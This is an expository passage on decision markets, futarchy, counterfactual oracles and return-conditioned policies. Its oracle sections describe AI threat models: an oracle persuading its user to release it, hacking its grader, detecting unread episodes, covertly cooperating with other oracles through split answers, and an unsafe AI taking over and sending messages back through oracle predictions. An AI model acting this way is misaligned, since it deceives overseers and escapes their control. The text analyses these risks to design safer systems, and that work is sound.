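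The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm formalized this problem in 2010 and proved that a different formula won't necessarily solve it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that their theorem covers every symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which ones the company wants. If the company always picks the option with the best forecast, no such rule can guarantee that a lone forecaster will lead it to the option it would really prefer.

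The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In them, people bet on how each option would turn out, the decision maker picks the option with the best odds, and the market cancels the bets on the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager choosing between two developers. The market currently gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. A trader who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can correct only A's odds, and earns nothing for doing so if the manager hires B. But if the trader also pushes B's odds below 70%, the manager hires A and the trader profits from the correction.

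### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honesty the uniquely best policy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. To see why, suppose the manager will never hire B. Two traders who agree about A but disagree about B then expect the same payment for any given report, because B's performance never affects the payment, so no payment rule can make honesty uniquely best for both.

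If every option has a nonzero chance of being taken, the remedy is to divide each grade by the chance of its option. Let d be that chance and s the forecast's expected grade if people take the option. The option then contributes d · (s / d) = s to the expected total. The chance cancels, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing it.

Suppose the company runs the project with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other project 10% of the time. With weighted grades, honesty earns 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67. Reporting 0.05 for A lowers that forecast's expected grade to 0.4575, so the lie earns 0.4575 + 0.91 = 1.3675. The weights are essential because without them honesty would earn 0.775 and the lie about 0.865.

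The company gets honest forecasts by running B one time in ten, which reduces its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.55. It could run B only one time in a thousand, but it would have to multiply the grade for B by a thousand. If the grades are payments, a single unlucky draw could be ruinous. Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. A company with a budget of $10,000 that could owe $1,000 on an option before weighting must give that option at least a 10% chance.

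A manager's commitment to hire at random is also hard to believe. Once the forecasts are in, the manager has a reason to ignore the dice and hire the better developer, and if traders expect this, they lose their incentive to be honest. Chen and colleagues call random hiring "simply not credible behavior". Hudson adds that people can't commit to taking options that are bad enough, and that training an AI with very small probabilities takes very large amounts of data.

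*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests grading forecasts of an observable proxy for the result. For example, both developers might complete a trial task before the manager hires one of them. The manager can then always hire the favorite, but the usefulness of the forecasts depends on how well the trial stands in for the result.

### Paying the forecaster for success

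The company can also grade some outcomes lower than others. In the example, it could take away a point whenever the project fails. If the project's true chance of success is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected grade becomes 2pq − p². An honest report still maximizes the expected grade, which is then q², or 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, so the forecaster no longer has any reason to steer the company towards B.

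This example is a simple case of a result in *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer. The paper proves that when the company always follows the forecaster's recommendation, a grading rule with good incentives must amount to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the project. In the example, each share pays 1 if the project succeeds. The price starts at zero and rises as the forecaster buys, reaching p when the forecaster holds 2p shares. The forecaster stops buying when the price reaches q, the true chance of success, and so reveals it. Holding shares also gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the better project.

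Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a rule with good incentives, such as paying the expert in shares, can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended option, not about its risk or the probability of a particular outcome. A rule that also rewarded honesty about those would again lead the expert to prefer predictable options. For example, if the best option has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad one has a single certain outcome, an ordinary quadratic grade gives an honest expert 0.1 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one. The result extends to several experts, and implies that they must not be able to bet against the project, since an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend an option likely to fail.

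Hudson objects that the company has to put a value on every outcome, which is often hard. The forecaster also becomes, in effect, an agent with a stake in the outcome. For example, an AI rewarded according to how satisfied people are may gain by changing what they want or by interfering with their ability to report it honestly.

### Grading forecasters against each other

Hudson's own proposal uses at least two forecasters and scores each one by its grade minus the average grade of the others. It does not require random choices or a value for every outcome. In one version, the company believes the most favorable forecast it receives for each project and runs the project that looks best on those forecasts.

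If both forecasters report 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the company runs B and both score 0.91 − 0.91 = 0. Either can do better by honestly reporting 0.6 for A, because the company then runs A and that forecaster scores 0.76 − 0.4575 = 0.3025. If one forecaster exaggerates and reports 0.9 for B, the company runs B and a rival who reported 0.1 gains 0.64. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the company towards an easy project, because that raises both grades equally.

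Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing its own report, the company gets its best option and an honest forecast of it. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with this property must be zero-sum, so this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. Forecasts of the options not taken can still be somewhat wrong. To make those accurate too, the company can choose at random among the options it finds acceptable, without ever having to try a terrible one.

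The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same things. If they don't, a badly informed forecaster may steer the company away from the option that forecaster knows least about. Suppose two forecasters both know that B has a 0.8 chance of success. A's chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, and only the second forecaster, which reports honestly, knows which. If the first reports its honest average of 0.7 for A, it loses 0.04 when A's chance is 0.9 and the company runs A, for an average loss of 0.02. If it instead reports 0.91 for B, it ensures that the company runs B and loses only 0.0121. The first forecaster therefore gains by lying, and the company misses the better project half the time.

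Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which the decision maker was more likely to take actions with better forecasts. The training deliberately rewarded models for how their forecasts affected the choice. With ordinary grades, accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum grades, both kept improving.

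Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that models had already learned. It worked fastest when the two competing forecasts came from the same model with different parts of the network randomly switched off. In that setup, it also did better than removing the reward for influencing the choice. The two forecasts sometimes disagreed, which is mildly reassuring about the shared-information assumption, but two noisy copies of one model are a weak test of what happens when one forecaster has important information that the other lacks.

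### When adopting a policy is news

Markets where traders bet on a policy's results, conditional on its adoption, have another problem even when every trader is honest. The price reflects E[U | adopted], but a decision maker wants E[U | do(adopted)], and the two differ when the adoption itself reveals something about the world. Evidential decision theory recommends acting on E[U | adopted].

Hanson's plan to govern by such markets, called futarchy, has drawn this objection for years. The forum post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) made it with an election example, and *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, compared conditional markets to observational studies. The current dispute began with Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). In one of its examples, traders think Tesla would do slightly better under a new chief executive,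 but they have also heard a rumor that the board's chair may hate the current one enough to damage the company. Firing the chief executive would suggest that the rumor is true, so the share price conditional on a firing could be lower even though the firing itself would help.

Futarchy's defenders hoped that letting the market make the decision would solve this. Dynomight replied with an example involving two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organizers will flip whichever coin has the higher contract price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other. If traders will learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a contract on B is worth almost $1 beforehand, because if B turns out to always land tails, its price will fall below A's and the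 bet will be refunded.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders did bid B far above A, although Dynomight acknowledged that prices were correct by the time the market closed. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepted that the earlier prices were biased, but argued that the bias arises only if new information appears after the market sets a price and before somebody makes the decision.

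Dynomight had also described a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organizers flip a coin immediately, and an equal chance that they reveal the truth about B. If B's price stays above A's until a reveal, the organizers flip B with probability ½ + ½ · 0.59 = 0.795. The probability that they flip B and it lands heads is 0.59, so a contract on B is worth 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents. The bias could lower the chance of heads by much more than one percentage point. If B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, its contract would still be worth 62 cents, and the organizers might flip it instead of a coin with a 60% chance.

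Hanson agreed that nobody should base decisions on such prices. The proposed solution is to run a separate market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. A bet on flipping B now can't benefit from anything people learn later. More generally, Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* recommends announcing when the decision will happen, letting people with inside information trade, and having the market decide. These measures suit a board with a fixed meeting date better than a government that has to respond to events as they happen.

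Dynomight also proved that no payment formula can make traders always bid their true beliefs if the market refunds every bet when the final price is too low. The argument is close to that of Chen and colleagues. Two traders might agree about what happens when the bets stand but disagree about what happens when they are refunded. Both expect the same return, so they will pay the same price, even though they disagree about the coin's overall chance of heads.

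This shows that prices can be wrong, but a wrong price doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. A commenter gave the example of a market in cancer treatments, one of which is to amputate the patient's left leg. Amputation is a bad idea unless certain scans come back a particular way, which has a 1% chance. Traders can safely overpay for the amputation contract while amputation looks unlikely to be chosen, because they will probably get their money back. Once their bids could cause it to be chosen, they have a reason to sell. This argument holds only if traders can still sell before the decision, so it fails when the decision can come without warning, as with the coins.

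### Can a market create its own bias?

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later critique, argues that markets can produce this bias even when nobody outside them has secret information. Its main example is a proposal to build a huge bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and slightly reduce national welfare. Traders might believe that a market would approve something so wasteful only in good times. Approval would then be evidence of a strong economy, which would raise the price conditional on approval.

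The essay's model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, each is equally likely, and the statue lowers welfare by 10. If the market approves the statue 80% of the time in good times and 20% in bad times, average welfare is 80 given approval and 60 given rejection. Approval is therefore associated with 20 points more welfare, even though the statue makes everyone worse off. A trader who ignored what approval implies about the times and priced only the statue's effect would lose money. Conversely, the market could reject a useful bailout because approving it would suggest that a crisis is coming.

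This model's weakness is that it assumes the link between approval and good times. If the market used these prices to decide, it would approve the statue in good and bad times alike, so approval would no longer indicate good times. Welfare given approval would then be 65. The price for rejection might stay at 60, since the market always refunds those bets, but average welfare after rejection would actually be 75. A trader with enough money to push the rejection price just above 65 could make a profit and stop the statue. Traders with less money would have no reason to try, so a false belief might survive in a small market. The essay makes a good case that this could happen, but not that it would happen by default.

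### Settling bets at random

Random choice would again break the link between adoption and everything else, but only if the bets are conditional on the decision being random. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise accept, which does less harm than adopting bad ones. A commenter asked whether the bets would need this extra condition. They would, because if the market normally accepts one proposal in ten, random rejections make up only about 0.6% of all rejections and barely affect the average. Similarly, deciding 5% of cases by coin flip would reduce the statue's lead only from 20 points to 18.5.

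If the market instead settles bets only when a coin flip made the decision, the prices become 65 for approval and 75 for rejection, the correct values. The essay's objection is that this design makes manipulation cheap. Suppose 1% of markets settle this way, and in the other 99% officials choose the favorite 80% of the time. A bad contractor who bids up its own price wins the contract about 79% of the time, but its bets count only 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to risk about 158 times the contract's value. Honest traders would have to tie up just as much money to oppose it, for the same 0.5% chance of a profit.

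*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a post defending futarchy, discusses addressing this by raising the stakes. If only one market in a thousand settles, each bet in it should pay a thousand times as much. Chen and colleagues use the same weighting, which restores the expected cost of manipulation. With 1% of markets settling and stakes a hundred times higher, the contractor could afford to risk only about 1.6 times the contract's value. To avoid needing a huge reserve of money, the organizers could open a thousand markets and settle one at random, letting traders use the same money in all of them.

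That seems a good answer to the arithmetic, although a contractor who values the contract enough may still pay to win it. Evidence from real organizations is thin. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features, and traders priced the weaker features much too high. The essay attributes this to selection, because traders may have assumed that Ford would test only promising features. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, who studied the markets, learned that some features never reached customers and that Ford may have canceled the bets on them. That would also have left traders with little reason to bet against those features.

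Some cryptocurrency projects use a version of futarchy that adopts a proposal if traders expect it to raise the price of the project's token. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can raise the "pass" price without creating matching value for token holders. It concludes that, for now, these systems need human reviewers to decide which proposals reach the market.

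## Answers graded only when nobody reads them, from the mid-2010s

In the mid-2010s, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using rare human checks to guide every decision of machines that act too fast for people to approve each step, such as those that trade assets or operate heavy machinery. Before each decision, the machine chooses at random whether to consult a person, with a probability of, for example, 1 in 100,000. The person may give a verdict long after the decision. Whether or not it consults anyone, the machine predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. Christiano called this a human in the counterfactual loop.

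Suppose a trading machine's rule is to buy anything it predicts will rise in price by tomorrow. The rule fails if the authorities are about to freeze the asset, or if the purchase would cause a political row. A machine that predicts a person's verdict on each trade can avoid such purchases even if nobody thought to forbid them. If it made a million trades a day, a person would have to judge only about ten of them.

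The machine acts on the verdict it expects given that the coin tells it to ask. The coin has to tell it to ask occasionally, because people who never review decisions get out of practice and the machine needs real verdicts to learn from. It may not need many, since a machine that has heard somebody ask for care with some boxes can predict that the person would object to dropping them. If the machine makes a bad decision, either it predicted the verdict wrongly or the person would have made the same mistake. But the scheme gives a machine no reason to accept supervision, and one that aimed to avoid supervision could ignore the coin.

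### A reward that readers can't affect

The same trick can protect people from the answers of an oracle, which is an AI that can only answer questions. An oracle still affects the world, because people act on what they read. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt et al., 2019) gives the example of a respected oracle that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence and the company fails, although it might have survived a different prediction. The prediction is self-confirming, meaning that it comes true partly because people read it. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to look for such predictions.

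In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), later revised with Xavier O'Rorke, Armstrong assumed a worse case, in which the oracle can find an argument that would persuade its user, Alice, to let it out, after which it could give itself the maximum reward. Alice can't recognize the argument in time, so she needs a reward that gives the oracle no reason to include it in an answer.

Armstrong's solution, the counterfactual oracle, relies on a rare random event called an erasure. If an erasure happens, the system hides the answer from everyone and grades it automatically once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the oracle immediately gets a reward of zero and its episode ends before Alice reads the answer, so it gains nothing by persuading her. Everitt and colleagues explain that the oracle has an incentive to influence the world only when nobody reads its answer, and therefore lacks the ability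 to do so. A companion paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), represents the design as two copies of the world, with the reward depending only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer.

The grading uses a proper scoring rule, as the company choosing between projects A and B did. Let F be the number Alice asks about, such as a company's profit, and o the oracle's answer. The expected value of a proper rule S(F, o) is highest when o equals the expected value of F. With the negative squared error, −(F − o)², and an F with mean m and variance v, the expected score is

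−v − (m − o)²,

and the best answer is o = m, because only the last term depends on o.

There are many other proper scoring rules. Armstrong gives a recipe that starts with any smooth function g whose graph curves upwards everywhere:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o).

The average reward is then g(o) + (m − o) g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. The tangent lies below the graph everywhere except at o, so the oracle gets the highest average reward, g(m), by answering m.

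The oracle's full reward is R = I_E S(F, o), where E is the erasure and I_E equals 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

E[R; o] = P(E; o) · E[S(F, o) | E; o].

This is a joint objective, so in general the oracle could gain by influencing E. The design removes that possibility with two assumptions. The answer has no effect on the chance of an erasure, which is always some small number ε, and an answer that nobody sees has no effect on F. With the squared-error rule, the expected reward is then

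−ε · (Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)²).

The oracle cannot control the variance or ε, so its best answer is o = E[F | E], its expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

Alice can ask for the probability of an event by letting F equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She can also ask several questions at once, with one erasure that hides all the answers and a reward that adds up their scores.

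### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong tested the design on 26 fictional companies, labeled A to Z. Each company's profit varied randomly around its own average, with a standard deviation of 1. The averages fell in steps of one, from 23 for company A to −2 for company Z. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. In each episode, it predicted the profit of a randomly chosen company.

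If an erasure hid the prediction, the company made its original profit. If people read the prediction, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. The network learned only from the erased episodes, but Armstrong measured its squared error on both the erased and the read episodes.

The error in erased episodes fell during training, while the error in read episodes started lower but leveled off well above zero. Both results follow from the feedback rule. An untrained network that predicts roughly zero is wrong by the whole profit in erased episodes but by only 70% of it in read ones, so its squared error in read episodes is about half as large. A perfectly trained network would have an average squared error of 1 in erased episodes, because profits vary randomly, and about 15.5 in read ones.

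If a company would make 6 when nobody reads the prediction, the oracle announces 6. Once people read that, the company makes 0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · 6 = 7.8. If the oracle instead announced 10.5, the company would make 0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · 10.5 = 10.5, exactly as predicted. An oracle that had the same information but learned from episodes in which people read its prediction would move towards 10.5. Armstrong's paper states that the oracle can never be right once people know its prediction, unless the profit is zero. That holds for an oracle that announces the profit the company would make if nobody read the prediction, but not for one that announces 10.5 in this example.

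The self-confirming answer is good for the company in this example but bad for it in the bankruptcy example. The oracle gets the same grade in both cases because the grade depends only on accuracy, which is why Armstrong didn't want the oracle choosing between self-confirming answers.

### An answer about a different world

One objection is that Alice will probably want to know what the company will make, which is 7.8, but the oracle has told her 6. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that questions of this kind describe the wrong world. Anyone who reads the answer makes the condition that nobody reads it false, and knew this before asking.

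In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) had defended the unread answer as at least easy to interpret, because it is what would have happened without the prediction. A self-confirming answer is a number that would come true if announced, and a reader who doesn't have a good understanding of how people will react has no idea where that number might lie. Armstrong also suggested asking for both answers. A gap between them, like the one between 6 and 10.5, shows how much influence the prediction could have.

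There can also be several self-confirming answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 the correct probability, because the startup then gets little money or effort. Announcing 0.9 likewise makes 0.9 correct, and 0.8 is also self-confirming, though only precariously. An oracle that picks one of these answers is deciding the startup's chance of success for reasons that have nothing to do with the question.

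Heitzig therefore wants the oracle to report a range, chosen by a fixed rule. The range is the smallest set of values such that, however people narrow it down and act on the result, the outcome is still in the set. Under some assumptions about how people react, the range runs from the forecast for an unread answer to the value that repeated asking would settle on. If Alice announced 6, then 7.8, then 8.88 and so on, she would approach 10.5, so the range for the company is 6 to 10.5.

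This is more informative than 6 alone, and the oracle has no choice to exploit, but the ranges can be wide. A version that includes every self-confirming answer gives the founder a range of 0.1 to 0.9. The oracle also needs information about how people would react to reports it never makes. Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this, since only the report people actually read is followed by an outcome.

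For some questions, the most useful answer is the one that would be correct if nobody read it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future dangers hope to make the prediction false by acting on it. "A flood will reach the town if you do nothing" is a useful answer, but an oracle that looked for self-confirming predictions would have no reason to give it unless the town was going to ignore the warning.

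### If the oracle can affect or foresee the erasure

The proof requires the chance of an erasure to be the same for every answer. This could fail if, for example, a filter withheld suspicious answers and the system treated them as erased. The sign of S would then affect which answer the oracle prefers. Suppose the company's expected profit is 6, with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an erasure is 1%. Under the rule −(F − o)², an honest answer scores −1 on average when it is erased, so its expected score is −0.01. An answer that could never be erased would score 0, so the oracle would have a reason to make sure people read its answer.

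Setting g(o) = o² in Armstrong's recipe gives the rule 2Fo − o². An honest answer scores 36 on average if an erasure hides it, for an expected reward of 0.36 overall. If announcing 7 would double the chance of an erasure, the score drops only to 35 and the expected reward rises to 0.70, so the oracle now lies to avoid being read. The two rules differ only by F², which the oracle can't influence, and they reward honesty in exactly the same way as long as the chance of an erasure is fixed.

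Erasures also have to be independent of everything else in the world. If they happened only during power cuts, the oracle would correctly report what companies earn during power cuts, rather than what they earn in general.

The oracle must not be able to predict whether people will read its answer, either. Otherwise the reward would not shape the answers they do read, just as it would not shape the wristband robot's behavior toward people it could tell would go unchecked. In 2026, evaluations found signs that some advanced language models can detect when they are being tested. An erasure system has an advantage over most tests because it can toss the coin after the oracle has answered. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* specifies this order and requires that the learning system be unable to predict the toss. Every case then looks the same to the system when it answers.

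### Can the grader be trusted?

In Armstrong's design, an automatic system grades the hidden answers. It stores each answer, looks up the value of F from a source chosen in advance, and calculates the score. Alice could supply the value herself, but she would have to do it dispassionately and without knowing what the oracle had predicted.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, at first considered such a grader safe because it only measures the distance between two numbers or texts, one of which people produced without seeing the other. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the oracle might find a way to influence the grader, since it is a physical machine. If the grader is merely very hard to hack, people are still running a system that is "looking for ways to hurt you."

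Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network so that its answers would have been closer to the correct ones, which doesn't push it towards hacking its grader. A network that hacked its way to a perfect grade would stop changing, but training would not have led it to hack. Christiano saw the real problem as inner alignment, which is whether a trained system ends up pursuing the goal its designers trained it for.

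Dai then explained why this might be difficult. One oracle might aim to match the correct value, while another aims to make the grader register a small error. They behave identically until they have an opportunity to hack the grader, so ordinary training can't distinguish them. Even the first oracle could succeed by breaking out and changing the correct value. The designers would need an oracle that acts as if it couldn't influence the correct value even when it can, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent."

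The proof also assumes that the oracle optimizes only its reward in the current episode. If it also optimized for reward in later episodes, it could use an answer that people read to get itself released, and collect its reward afterwards. Participants in the discussion agreed that common training methods optimize each episode separately. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, warned that a network might still learn a longer-term goal if that goal happened to be simpler. Turner's objection is therefore a sound criticism of the proof, which assumes a secure grader and a short-sighted oracle. The danger that remains in practice depends on what kind of oracle training produces.

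### Asking again, and asking somebody else

The oracle describes a world in which an erasure has just happened, so its answers depend on what people do after one. Armstrong considered it crucial that Alice wait until the outcome is known and the oracle has received its grade, rather than ask again.

Suppose that Alice doesn't wait after an erasure but repeats the question until she gets an answer, and that the oracle answers o every time. When an erasure hides the first answer, people soon read a later one, and the company makes 0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · o. The oracle is therefore accurate only if o = 4.2 + 0.6 · o, which gives o = 10.5. This is the self-confirming prediction again, even though all the oracle does is estimate E[F | E] correctly.

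The oracle could instead assume that erasures will also hide all the repeated answers. If each erasure has a 1% chance, three in a row have a one-in-a-million chance, and the oracle would be predicting what happens in a world where Alice has grown very frustrated with it.

Other people's oracles cause the same problem. Holtman notes that the answers become harder to interpret if people turn to a second oracle when the first one shows them a blank screen. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle, each with its own 1% chance of an erasure, and readers react to whichever answer they can see. When an erasure hides one firm's answer, people still read the other's 99% of the time. If both oracles announce o, accuracy requires

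o = 0.01 · 6 + 0.99 · (4.2 + 0.6 · o),

so o is about 10.39. Nearly all of the self-confirming effect has returned, without either oracle trying to manipulate anyone. If both firms used the same coin, so that a single erasure hid both answers, each oracle would announce 6. That would require rival firms to coordinate, and to know about each other's oracles.

Oracles that reason about each other are more dangerous. Armstrong argues in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that the design fails if oracles can cooperate without communicating. An oracle gains nothing from answers that people read, but it could use such an answer to persuade them to do something that raises another oracle's grade. If two oracles reason alike, each may expect the other to do the same. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes would have no reason to do this, because helping the other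 oracle doesn't cause the other to help it. But at best Alice can choose how her own oracle reasons, and the other one may belong to somebody else.

Armstrong's other design, which restricts the oracle to a short list of answers, doesn't prevent cooperation either. In his example, Alice faces 100 doors, one of which hides a prize. She asks one oracle for the first digit of the winning door's number and another for the second. If a dangerous message takes six bits, neither oracle can send it alone, because a choice between ten digits carries just over three bits, but together they can. Alice can't grade either oracle until she has both digits and opens a door. She would be safer with a question she can split into stages, such as ten doors that each lead to ten more, with a sign behind the correct first door. She could then grade the first oracle before asking the second.

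### Messages from an AI that doesn't exist yet

In 2019 Armstrong's post *Contest* offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. One entrant proposed that the users first commit to waiting a week if an erasure hides the answer, and then writing the most useful message they can to their past selves. After making this commitment, they would ask the oracle what that message would be. It might contain winning lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

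The same entrant saw a serious danger in this. Suppose that in the world where an erasure hides the answer, an unsafe AI takes over before the week ends and writes the message itself. An accurate oracle would predict that message, and people in the ordinary world would read it. The message could persuade them to build the AI or trick them into running its code. The attack comes through F, which was supposed to be harmless, even though the oracle has no hostile aims and has followed its reward perfectly.

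For this to work, the AI would have to work to benefit a world other than its own. In its world the erasure has already happened, so its message can't cause anything in a world where people read the answer. It would write the message only if it made decisions as though its choice also determined what the oracle had predicted. This reasoning is much like taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and an AI could be designed or trained to use it.

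An oracle that looks one week ahead is exposed only to AIs that appear within that week. But if its users keep consulting oracles after an erasure, next week's message can include another oracle's prediction for the week after, and so on. A message from decades ahead could then pass back through a chain of oracles. Relying on oracles for AI safety research would make this worse, because the predictions come from a world in which the oracle's answer was erased and the research went without its help.

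The chain is fairly easy to break. After an erasure, people can stop using oracles for the period the hidden answer was about, and insurance can cover the cost of going without. The world the oracle describes then contains no other predictions to pass on, and since erasures are rare, users seldom have to wait. Each oracle could instead assume that an erasure hides every oracle's answers during that period, but this requires defining exactly which systems count as oracles. Limiting predictions to the next few minutes would also help, since an AI would have to take over and reward the oracle within that time.

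None of these defences covers the case where an unsafe AI appears on its own within the period of a single prediction. That is unlikely for a one-week forecast while such AIs are a distant prospect, but it becomes more likely as they get closer, so the entrant concluded that people should use oracles less as the risk grows. The defences are also weak without coordination, because a rule that stops one group from using oracles after an erasure doesn't stop another group from carrying on. With two oracles and separate erasures, the AI might exist only because people read one oracle's answer, and it could then reward the other. A chain had at first seemed able only to hasten an AI that was coming anyway.

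Dai points out that an unfriendly government, like a hostile AI, could gain control of the data that determines the correct answer. If the oracle foresees this, its most accurate answer is whatever that government would enter.

### Supervised learning with some of the answers hidden

The counterfactual oracle is close to supervised learning, the standard way to train a network on examples with known answers. Dai argues that, in machine-learning terms, an erasure just means that the system has picked this episode for training. People or instruments produce the correct answer without seeing the oracle's, a simple program compares the two, and the network adjusts. Unlike in common practice, training never stops, and a random draw picks the training examples from the questions people really ask.

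Christiano reached the same view of the human in the counterfactual loop. Developers usually collect examples, train a system on them and then release it. The examples go out of date and may contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Training on a random sample of current cases deals with both problems. If the system can't predict which cases will be drawn, it can't tell them apart from the rest, so a system that does well on the sample should do well on the other cases too.

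That guarantee concerns average performance and is weaker for rare disasters. Suppose the system keeps one answer in a thousand unread for training, and one answer in a million is dangerous. The first dangerous answer then has a 99.9% chance of being read. Dai added that a network may perform badly while adjusting to a change in the world, and that an approximate prediction of what a person would write might come from something with a person's abilities but not a person's values. Dai therefore called it wrong or misleading to describe the design as safe, as Armstrong's paper had.

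Relying on erasures also makes training slow. With a 1% chance of an erasure, Alice gets one training example for every hundred questions, and if she asks about events a year away, she waits a year for it. Holtman's version has no real erasures. The oracle plans with a model of the world in which its screen is always blank, even though its users always see an answer. It therefore lacks records of what people do when they see a blank screen. Holtman regards Armstrong's erasures as a form of exploration that supplies those records. Records of people receiving answers to unrelated questions might serve as a substitute, since those answers gave them no information about the current question. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats counterfactual oracles as closely related to oracles trained to ignore the consequences of their answers altogether.

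The design works best when readers' reactions have little to do with what makes the answer valuable. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, by Armstrong, reports that the best suggestions for a counterfactual oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have produced themselves. Dai's entry asked for the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, over some future period. If an erasure hides the prediction, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program measures how similar the predicted posts are to the real ones. Otherwise, researchers can read the predicted posts early. Heitzig's objection has little force here, because a good proof or experiment design is just as useful in a world where nobody had to write it. The grader is a bigger worry, because a program that compares essays is much easier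 to fool than one that subtracts two numbers.

Questions about what to do take more preparation. In the *Contest* post, Armstrong imagines a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder commits to picking two teams at random if a random erasure hides the answer, paying both for a year, and judging which did better. The oracle names the team that would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. This gives the funder useful advice, but the funder must be willing to spend a year's money on two random teams whenever an erasure occurs.

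## Policies trained to imitate success, from 2019

Supervised learning can produce actions as well as forecasts. In 2019 several researchers proposed labelling records of past behaviour with the return, meaning the total reward over one episode, and training a network on them. The network would then act as agents did in episodes with a very high return, which is the conditioning event. Such a network is called a return-conditioned policy, and the model that copied schools with an average of 80 was an example.

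Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an agent from rewards, often relies on estimates of an action's value, which is the reward the agent can expect after taking it. These estimates are hard to learn because an action's value depends on what the agent does later, so the correct values change whenever the agent improves. Engineers stabilize learning with techniques such as target networks, which are copies of the value estimate that stay frozen for a while to provide a steady target. Many methods also give later rewards less weight than earlier ones, partly because this simplifies the proofs. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, objected that such discounting distorts the problem.

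In supervised learning, each example has a fixed correct answer, but a reward shows only how good an action was, not which action would have been best. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) quotes Barto and Dietterich, who considered in 2004 whether reinforcement learning could be turned into supervised learning and concluded, "In general, there is no way to do this."

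Schmidhuber's solution was to give the policy the desired return as an input. An action that led to a return of 3 is then a correct example of how to get 3, even if it is a poor way to get 10. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) uses the same idea to turn bad episodes into useful training data.

### Label, learn, ask

Upside-down reinforcement learning, as Srivastava and colleagues implemented it, starts with a collection of episodes, which can come from random actions. For a given moment in an episode, the program adds up the reward that came afterwards, called the return, and counts the remaining steps. The network learns to use the situation, the return and the number of steps to predict the action the agent took. To use the network, people ask for a high return within a certain number of steps. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the requested return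 and one from the number of steps.

In a small example, an agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the only available action gives a reward of −1. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. According to the records, the agent should take action 1 for a return of 2 in one step, action 2 for a return of 1 in one step, and action 1 for a return of 1 in two steps (2 − 1 = 1).

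One long episode can supply many examples, since every pair of start and end times gives a different one. Schmidhuber calculated that 1,000 steps yield roughly half a million. The agent can also collect better episodes as it learns. Srivastava and colleagues kept the best episodes so far, asked the network for returns between their average and one standard deviation above it, and trained on the resulting episodes. Asking for higher returns relies on the network to generalize. For example, a network trained on balls hit with different forces should produce a harder hit when asked for a faster ball.

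In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a fixed set of records. They used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and gave it the desired return along with the past situations and actions. The model matched or beat leading methods for learning from fixed records on Atari games, simulated robots and a task that involved finding a key. They write in the abstract that it "simply outputs the optimal actions," without estimating values.

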